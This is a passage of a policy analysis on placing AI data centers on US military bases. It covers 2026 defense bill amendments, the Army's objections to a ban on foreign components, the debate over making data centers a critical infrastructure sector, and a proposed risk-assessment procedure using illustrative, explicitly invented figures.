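After a data center opened, the secretary would have reported every year on its operation, including any security incidents, supply-chain risks, staff problems and power failures. The secretary would also have reported whether the department was considering a "kick out" clause for cases of unacceptable risk. This would not have given the department a right to terminate the lease, which would already be in force by the first report, and the lessee would have to agree to any new clause. For the clause to be much use, Congress would need to require it before the lease was signed.

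The House Armed Services Committee rejected Democratic amendments on data centers at its meeting of 4 June, then approved the bill by 44 votes to 12, according to *House panel rejects data center, offshore drilling amendments to NDAA* (Picon and Davidson, 2026). The article does not name Garamendi's amendment, so it is unclear whether the committee voted on it or he withdrew it. Either way, it failed at that stage, since the bill the committee sent to the House, the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), lists no such certification among its sections.

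A stricter proposal to prohibit AI data centers on all federal land, including bases, also failed. House Republicans rejected the amendment to the spending bill from Rep. Rashida Tlaib, a Michigan Democrat, who then introduced it as a separate bill, according to Mother Jones' *Trump’s Push to Build Data Centers for the US Military* (2026).

### Mills's ban on foreign components

The committee did accept an amendment from Rep. Cory Mills, a Florida Republican, to restrict certain components from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, which became section 2825 of the House bill. A company with a data center on the department's land could not put in or run equipment that held certain advanced chips, chipsets, circuit boards or other parts that the Pentagon considers risky because of where they are made, according to Newsmax's *Army Warns House Bill Jeopardizes Data Center Plans* (2026). The House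 passed the bill with this provision on 22 July 2026.

Mills's amendment would close a gap. The law already restricts what the Pentagon itself may buy, and from January 2027 it is due to bar certain circuit boards from the same four countries. Those rules may not cover a lessee's servers, even on Army land, because the Pentagon does not buy them. The amendment might leave a smaller gap for tenants that bring their own racks, since they lease space from the lessee, not the department. The provision would need to cover their equipment too.

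#### The Army's objection

The Army began arguing against the ban the day after the committee vote. An anonymous senior official told reporters that American industry does not yet make some of the necessary components, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Army Warns Lawmakers Draft Legislation Risks Data Center Push* (2026). Mother Jones reported that the Army later called the measure an "unworkable standard" that would drive away commercial partners and over $1.3 billion in private capital.

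Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, similarly argued that the limits would harm the supply chain when production is already expensive and would discourage companies from working with the military, according to the Association of Defense Communities' *Congressional Restrictions Would Limit AI Development, Pentagon Claims* (2026). The association places the restrictions in the House appropriations bill, whereas Mills's ban is in the authorization bill. This may be a mistake or a reference to a second measure, since Bloomberg Government counted two proposals against Chinese equipment.

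The Army's point about supply is plausible, given how much equipment data center builders buy from China. A rule that nobody could meet would stop the projects without making the equipment any safer. The $1.3 billion investment figure is harder to judge. At $40 million per megawatt, it would pay for about 33 megawatts, a third of the initial capacity the Army wants at Fort Bliss, so it presumably covers only early spending or leaves out the chips.

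Mills presented his amendment as a way to protect bases from Chinese components in their data centers (Quesada, 2026, *Cory Mills Unveils Amendment Protecting Military Installations From Chinese Components*). He and the Army could both be right, since his argument is about danger and the Army's is about supply. The Army's own November request restricts suppliers, so the Army accepts some restrictions and objects to how far the ban would go.

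A narrower rule could address much of both sides' concerns. Congress could immediately ban foreign parts that communicate with the outside or run software their makers can change, because such parts could let an outsider spy on the site or shut it down. It could phase in the ban on simpler parts as other suppliers appear, allowing temporary waivers that the department must report. A plain circuit board in a power supply is less dangerous than a cooling controller with a modem, so it makes little sense to delay construction equally for both. Nobody has yet proved sabotage through Chinese power equipment in the United States, which is another reason to begin with the parts that could do the most harm.

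### The spending bill and the Senate

The House Appropriations Committee took a different approach, adding language to its $1.07 trillion defense spending bill that requires scrutiny of proposed data centers on bases (Picon, 2026, *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan*). It then approved the bill in late June by 34 votes to 27. How much the language achieves will depend on what the Pentagon must disclose and whether it must do so before signing a lease.

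The Senate Armed Services Committee's bill has no direct equivalent of Garamendi's certification among its section titles. The U.S. Senate's *An original bill to authorize appropriations for fiscal year 2027* (2026) does include several sections that seem to overlap with these concerns:

| Section | Subject, from the title | Closest concern |
|---|---|---|
| 315 | Mandatory grid impact and infrastructure power requirements for enhanced use leases | Shared electricity |
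| 1625 | Data center infrastructure strategy and roadmap for military installations | Choosing sites |
| 1655 | Prototyping secure artificial intelligence data centers | Security standards |
| 2872 | Plan for dealing with equipment and computing sites that a foreign adversary owns or controls | Foreign equipment |

Section 315 is the only one of these whose title mentions the leases, and it concerns power. Section 2872 is probably the closest to Mills's ban, but its title refers only to a plan. Section 1655 could matter more in the long run if it led to a tested design, because there is no general federal standard yet for a high-security AI data center.

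The two chambers are closer on some related equipment. Both bills would ban the department from buying Chinese-made optical fiber and ban certain foreign-linked connected vehicles from its property. Connected vehicles carry cameras and modems. The vehicle ban could affect what construction workers drive to a leased plot.

In mid-October the Senate's version was still the committee's bill, which *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared with the text that the full House had passed. The two chambers then had to agree on a single bill, and negotiators often drop or soften provisions that only one chamber has approved. Mills's ban and the appropriators' language were therefore both proposals at that point.

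The law already in force requires much less. Section 1531 of the 2026 authorization act requires the defense secretary to ensure that plans for data centers on bases take account of energy and usage needs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. If the Army signs a lease at Fort Bliss before Congress acts, the only protections against foreign components, undisclosed owners and refused inspections will be those its negotiators have written into the lease. A later law could add requirements, but the lessee might demand compensation for meeting them.

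## How to assess the risk before a lease is signed

The Army and the Air Force can write strict conditions into a lease, but first they need to know which dangers at a particular base are worth paying to reduce. Four existing reviews could each provide part of the answer, but none clearly requires anyone to assess how the base and the data center would affect each other's risk of attack.

### What the existing reviews cover

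Mission assurance is the Defense Department's process for keeping its most important work running during an attack, an accident or a storm. Under the department's 2018 instruction, staff list a base's missions and the assets each mission needs, such as a runway or a substation, and rate how badly losing each asset would harm the mission. Assessors then look for threats and weaknesses, and commanders decide whether to fix each weakness or accept it.

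This process comes closest to a joint assessment, because it can include private property that a mission depends on. If the Army ran weapons systems in the data center at Fort Bliss, the data center should be on the list. A purely commercial data center would support no mission, so the assessment would consider it only as a hazard to something else and would not count the company's own losses. The process also deals mainly with existing bases. If assessors arrive after the data center has opened, they can still recommend a better fence, but it is too late to recommend a different site.

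The department's security planning manual for buildings dates from 2008 and helps planners decide how much protection a project needs. A planning team values what will be in the building, judges who might attack it and how, and sets a level of protection for the designers to meet. If that costs too much, the team can accept more risk. The manual covers eavesdropping, break-ins, vehicle bombs and mortars, so it would be useful against most peacetime threats, but it does not deal with cruise missiles. It also concentrates on the building being planned, so a team that followed it would not have to consider whether the data center made the rest of the base a more likely target.

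An environmental review must cover effects on the building's neighbors as well as the building itself, and it normally produces a public document. It covers water, noise, air quality and similar matters, but courts disagree about whether it must cover an attack. In 2006 the federal appeals court for California and other western states ruled that nuclear regulators could not simply refuse to consider a terrorist attack on a store of used reactor fuel. In 2009 the federal appeals court for New Jersey ruled that regulators did not have to consider an attack on a reactor there, because the link between the license and the harm was too remote.

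The Air Force might therefore have to consider an attack in its review for Edwards but not in its review for McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst, and neither ruling binds the courts in Texas or Utah. In 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to give agencies wide discretion over what these reviews cover, which makes it harder for residents to compel an agency to consider an attack. Agencies also don't have to act on what a review finds, so the Army could describe a serious danger and still sign the lease.

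The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which investigated the MineOne cryptocurrency mine, considers the threat from the foreign buyer, the vulnerability of the property and the consequences for national security. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) advises developers to check early whether a site is close to a listed military installation and to document the analysis. But even when the site is on a base, the committee normally has nothing to review if the lessee and its investors are American, however dangerous a shared substation might be.

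Garamendi's proposed certification to Congress would have come closer to requiring a joint assessment, but it failed in the House committee. The secretary of the Army or the Air Force could still order a joint assessment without a new law.

### Whether data centers should be a critical infrastructure sector

The government has a similar gap at the national level. It divides critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose loss would badly damage security, the economy or public health, into 16 sectors such as energy and water, each with at least one lead agency. CISA coordinates the arrangement, which relies on partnerships that let companies and officials discuss weaknesses in confidence, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

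Data centers have no critical infrastructure sector of their own. The American Security Project concluded in June 2026 that, as a result, no agency is responsible for analyzing new threats to them, coordinating with the industry and leading the response to an attack. It proposes making AI data centers the 17th sector, with CISA as the lead agency. The president could do this by amending a 2024 national security memorandum. The sector would include only sites that add more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand, the threshold in the July 2025 executive order. Most planned data centers on bases would probably qualify.

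Montgomery (2026), a retired rear admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told a House subcommittee in April that data centers fall partly under the communications sector and partly under the information technology sector. CISA already leads both sectors. A data center that does a lot of military work might also belong to the defense industrial base, which the Defense Department leads. Several agencies may therefore have some responsibility for a leased data center, but none is clearly in charge of the whole site.

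#### The case for a new sector

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone* (2026) argues for a broader sector that would include AI models and chips as well as data centers. It uses a four-part test that CISA proposed: the sector's members must perform a common function, losing them must do severe damage, existing rules must fail to manage the risk, and the sector must benefit from coordination.

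Large data centers probably meet the first two conditions. The October 2025 failure of one Amazon region disrupted banks, airlines and phone companies, and Montgomery notes that a simple configuration error caused it. Whether existing rules are failing is more debatable, since data centers already belong partly to two sectors. The benefit of coordination depends on how well CISA can carry it out.

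Designation as critical infrastructure would give companies access to federal help, often free, including threat intelligence, security software and support after an attack, according to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*. Rep. Andy Ogles, who chairs the House subcommittee, complained that the present framework does not make clear which agency should understand the risk and coordinate with industry (ClearanceJobs, *Congress Questions Whether AI Data Centers Should Be Declared Critical Infrastructure*, 2026). Britain already treats data centers as a separate sector, and all the witnesses at Ogles's April hearing agreed that Congress should do the same, MeriTalk reported.

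Sector boundaries will also affect who has to report an attack. A 2022 law will require many companies in the 16 sectors to tell CISA about serious cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours, once CISA completes the rules. Mondaq's *Scope Issues For Cos. To Consider Ahead Of Cyber Rules*, published in September, said final rules were expected in the fall and warned that companies that fall between two sectors may not know whether the rules apply to them. A separate sector would remove some of that doubt. But the reports would go to CISA, so the lease would still need to require the tenant to warn the base commander directly.

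#### The case against, and what has changed

The main objection is that the existing sectors do not work well enough to copy. Bob Kolasky, a former head of CISA's risk management center, told CyberScoop that the 16 critical infrastructure sectors are "all over the place" in how they function, although he expects data center operators to receive a designation eventually. Some sector plans have not been updated in more than ten years, according to the Office of Sen. Warner (2026), which in June announced a bill that would require new ones.

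CISA may also lack the staff. Montgomery supports a designation, but he testified that 40% of the agency's positions in key areas were vacant and that the administration wanted to cut its funding by another $707 million. Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, predicted that departments would fight over which should lead on AI, because Commerce and the Treasury have become more involved.

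The lessees could also get help without a new sector. In July the Department of Homeland Security introduced ANCHOR-CI, a program that lets CISA call companies together quickly and lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors. The director could use it to bring Carlyle or CyrusOne into the present system without waiting for the president or Congress. ANCHOR-CI replaces a council that the department suspended in 2025, and Kolasky thinks it is too early to tell whether the program will work better. U.S. Congress' *Data Infrastructure Risk Reduction Act* (2026), Subramanyam's bill to protect people who live near data centers, would also require a strategy for defending the data centers.

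The administration has given data centers more attention but has not made them their own critical infrastructure sector. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the administration's March 2026 cyber strategy lists data centers among the infrastructure to protect but drops the previous strategy's call for mandatory security requirements in some sectors. In its October strategy, CISA promises better monitoring of industrial control systems and stronger supply chains (Help Net Security's *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries out of US critical* (2026)). There were still 16 sectors in early November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Taps Brian Mazanec to Lead Infrastructure Security Division*. Later that month, the White House announced a government-wide effort to protect critical infrastructure (*President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical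 Infrastructure* (2026)), so the administration's position could still change.

A 17th critical infrastructure sector would probably help somewhat, if CISA had enough staff to run it. For the leases, adding each lessee to an existing sector would be quicker and might bring most of the same benefits. Either way, the Army would still have to decide whether each data center belongs on its proposed base.

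### A procedure for one base

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) raises the similar question of which computing work can go to which sites abroad, and on what conditions. Brookings began a nine-month project in August to develop a way to compare the risks. The Army and the Air Force could start sooner with a simpler procedure.

The assessment team should include utility engineers, counterintelligence staff and people who run the base's missions. It should not report to the office negotiating the lease, because that office wants a deal, and it should finish its work before the service signs a binding term sheet. For the nine bases in the November request, the team could start studying the missions now, while bidders prepare their proposals.

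#### Missions, workloads and connections

The team first lists what the base does and how long each activity can stop without serious harm. A training school could perhaps close for a week, while an airfield sending troops to war might be able to stop for only an hour. The team then lists the data center's expected work, including anything the military will run there and any plan to train a leading AI model.

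The assessment team should also list everything that connects the data center and the base, such as power lines, water mains, fiber, roads, shared staff, software and views from the roof. For each connection, the team estimates what would stop if it failed and how long repairs would take. A water main break that takes two days to repair would be a nuisance for a training school but a serious problem for a hospital.

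#### Scenarios for peace, crisis and war

The team next chooses a few threats, each with a particular attacker, aim and amount of warning. In peacetime, a foreign intelligence service might recruit a maintenance technician. In a crisis, hackers might interfere with the cooling while units on the base prepared to deploy. WilmerHale describes a similar attack in October 2026, when intruders gained access to refrigeration controllers at hundreds of French supermarkets and raised the temperatures, forcing stores to discard stock. In a war, an enemy might fire cruise missiles at the data center.

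The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026) tells officials to quantify risk realistically and avoid "extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios". This is a good reason to leave out a ground invasion of Texas, but it would be a mistake to leave out missile strikes too. Iran has already attacked commercial data centers in a war, and what an enemy would gain from attacking an American one could change a great deal over a lease of 25 or 50 years.

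#### Harm with the data center, without it and elsewhere

For each scenario, the team estimates the harm to the base as it is now and with the data center. Only the difference counts for or against the lease. If an enemy would have attacked Fort Bragg's airfield anyway, that damage appears in both estimates and cancels out. The difference can also be a benefit, for example if the developer's power plant keeps the base running through a blackout. The team should record deaths, days of delay and financial losses separately, because people may agree about all three and still disagree about how to value a brigade's delay in money.

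The team then compares the plan with the same data center on private land, perhaps 20 miles away. The company would not have military patrols there, and different neighbors would face the danger of an attack. The Army could still rent computing from that site and get emergency power some other way. Without this comparison, the Army could easily credit the base location with benefits that the data center would also provide off base.

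#### Conditions and later reviews

Each condition in the lease should reduce a harm that the team has found. Separate transformers would make a long blackout on the base less likely but would not reduce the risk of spying, though background checks might. If no affordable condition would reduce a serious harm, the service should look for another plot or turn the project down. A senior official who is not responsible for bringing in private investment should sign the decision and list the risks that the service has accepted.

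The assessment will go out of date, so the lease should require notice before a tenant brings in its own equipment, an AI company starts training a leading model or the lessee changes owner. The service should also reassess when the base gains a mission or a military unit wants to rent computing, since military work could make a commercial hall a lawful target. A full review every few years would catch smaller, unreported changes.

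### A calculation with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows how the risk to the base might compare with the benefit to the data center. **All the numbers are invented.** The results are averages over many years, and in most years nothing would happen.

| | Yearly chance | Effect | Loss | Yearly average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added risk to the base | 0.5% added chance of attack | 0.2 chance that the attack disrupts the base | $10 billion | $10 million cost |
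| Benefit to the data center from base security | 2% chance of attempted sabotage | 0.2 fall in the chance of success | $2 billion | $8 million benefit |

On these numbers, the costs of putting the data center on the base exceed the benefits by $2 million a year. If separate power lines and a better layout halve the chance that an attack disrupts the base, from 0.2 to 0.1, the cost to the base falls to $5 million and the benefits exceed the costs by $3 million.

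The base bears the cost while the lessee gets the benefit, so the lessee would want the lease with or without the separation and would have little reason to pay for it. At a discount rate of 5%, saving the base $5 million a year for 25 years is worth about $70 million today. If the separation cost $40 million, it would be worthwhile for the country but not for the lessee, so the Army would have to require it. The Army could also ask for a higher rent to cover the remaining risk, since the market price of similar land does not include the danger to a neighboring base.

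The result depends heavily on the added chance of attack. Without the extra separation, costs equal benefits when that chance is 0.4%, which no intelligence agency could reliably distinguish from 0.5%. Two honest analysts could easily give estimates as far apart as 0.1%, which would reduce the cost to the base to $2 million a year, and 2%, which would raise it to $40 million.

### Cox's criticism of the formula

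Even with better estimates, multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence would still have problems, as the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox explained in a 2008 article in the journal *Risk Analysis*. He was writing about terrorism and the methods the Department of Homeland Security used to set priorities, but his objections apply at least as strongly to attacks by foreign states.

One objection is that the three numbers may rise and fall together. The first calculation used an average chance of disruption and an average cost. In practice, an attack during a war would probably be more likely to disrupt the base and would also do more harm, because the base would be busy sending forces abroad. Here is another invented example, with almost the same averages:

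| | Peaceful year | War year |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of having such a year | 99% | 1% |
| Added chance of attack in that year | 0.25% | 25% |
| Chance that the attack disrupts the base | 5% | 35% |
| Cost of the disruption | $1 billion | $19 billion |
| Average added loss in that year | $125,000 | About $1.7 billion |

The chance of an added attack is still about 0.5% a year, and those attacks have the same average chance of disruption, about 20%, and the same average cost, about $10 billion. But the added risk to the base rises from $10 million a year to almost $17 million, because the most damaging attacks are also the most likely to succeed. Nearly all of that risk comes from the war year. If the benefit to the data center stayed at $8 million, it would far exceed the added risk in peacetime but fall far short of it in a war, which a single yearly average does not show.

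Cox also objected to treating an intelligent enemy's choice as a fixed probability, like the chance of a storm. Attackers look for the easiest way to get what they want. If guards made the data center hard to enter, half the saboteurs might try hacking instead, which the guards would do little to stop. The benefit of base security in the first calculation would then fall from $8 million to $4 million. Separation could have a similar weakness, since an enemy who saw that the power lines on the base were well protected might attack a substation outside the fence.

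The results for different bases can't simply be added together either. An enemy with few long-range missiles may have to choose between Dugway and Fort Bliss, so a new target at one might slightly reduce the danger to the other. But in a large war, the enemy might attack several bases at once, and the backup sites that each assessment relied on could fail together.

In 2010 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reached a similar conclusion about the department's methods. The committee thought it sensible to divide risk into threat, vulnerability and consequence, but considered multiplying them inadequate for terrorism because the three depend on one another.

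The formula is still useful for making people state their assumptions, and it works reasonably well for fires, thefts and equipment failures, because insurers and utilities have long records of them. There is no such record from which to estimate the probability that China or Russia will attack a data center on the American mainland, so an expert's estimate will mostly reflect the expert's views about world politics.

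### What scenario comparison offers instead

The Army can work out which design would leave a base better off in a war without knowing how likely a war is. It can compare several designs under the same set of conditions and look for any that do well in every one. The table does this for an imaginary base whose data center has only commercial customers.

| Scenario | On base, with shared power and roads | On base, with separate power and roads | On private land 20 miles away |
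|---|---|---|---|
| Peace: a spy works as a technician | He can watch the base on his way to work | He sees little of the base | He sees nothing of the base |
| Crisis: hackers black out the public grid | The base gets the developer's power, but a fault in the data center could cut it off | The base gets the developer's power through its own protected connection | The base relies on its diesel generators |
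| War: a missile destroys the data center | The base may lose power, and people nearby may die | The base probably keeps its power, but people nearby may die | The base is unharmed, but the data center's new neighbors may die |

In every row, separate power and roads are better for the base than shared ones, so the team can recommend them without agreeing on the chance of war and only has to decide whether they are worth the money. Choosing between the separated site and private land is harder, because the separated site gives the base emergency power in a crisis but exposes it to more danger in a war. If the team can't agree, it can work out the chance of war at which the decision would change, and let a senior official judge whether the real chance is higher or lower.

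Scenario comparison has its own weaknesses. A team that wanted the project could choose only threats that the base handled well, and a dramatic missile attack might get more attention than the failure of a water pump. It would help to use Cox's recommended alternative to the formula, which is to predict the attacker's best response to each defense before choosing one. A base could do this fairly cheaply by asking a separate group to plan an attack on the proposed design, then changing the design before construction begins. The group's findings would have to stay secret.

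The comparison may also reveal options that the negotiators have not considered. In the table, the separated site's main advantage over private land is emergency power, which comes from the developer's power plant, not the computers. The Army's November request already allows a bidder to propose a power plant alone. Putting the plant on the base and the data center on private land might give the base most of the benefit without computing halls beside it. The developer would then need either power lines to the data center or other customers for the electricity, which might make the project unprofitable. But a proper assessment would require the Army to explain why it prefers to have both on the base.
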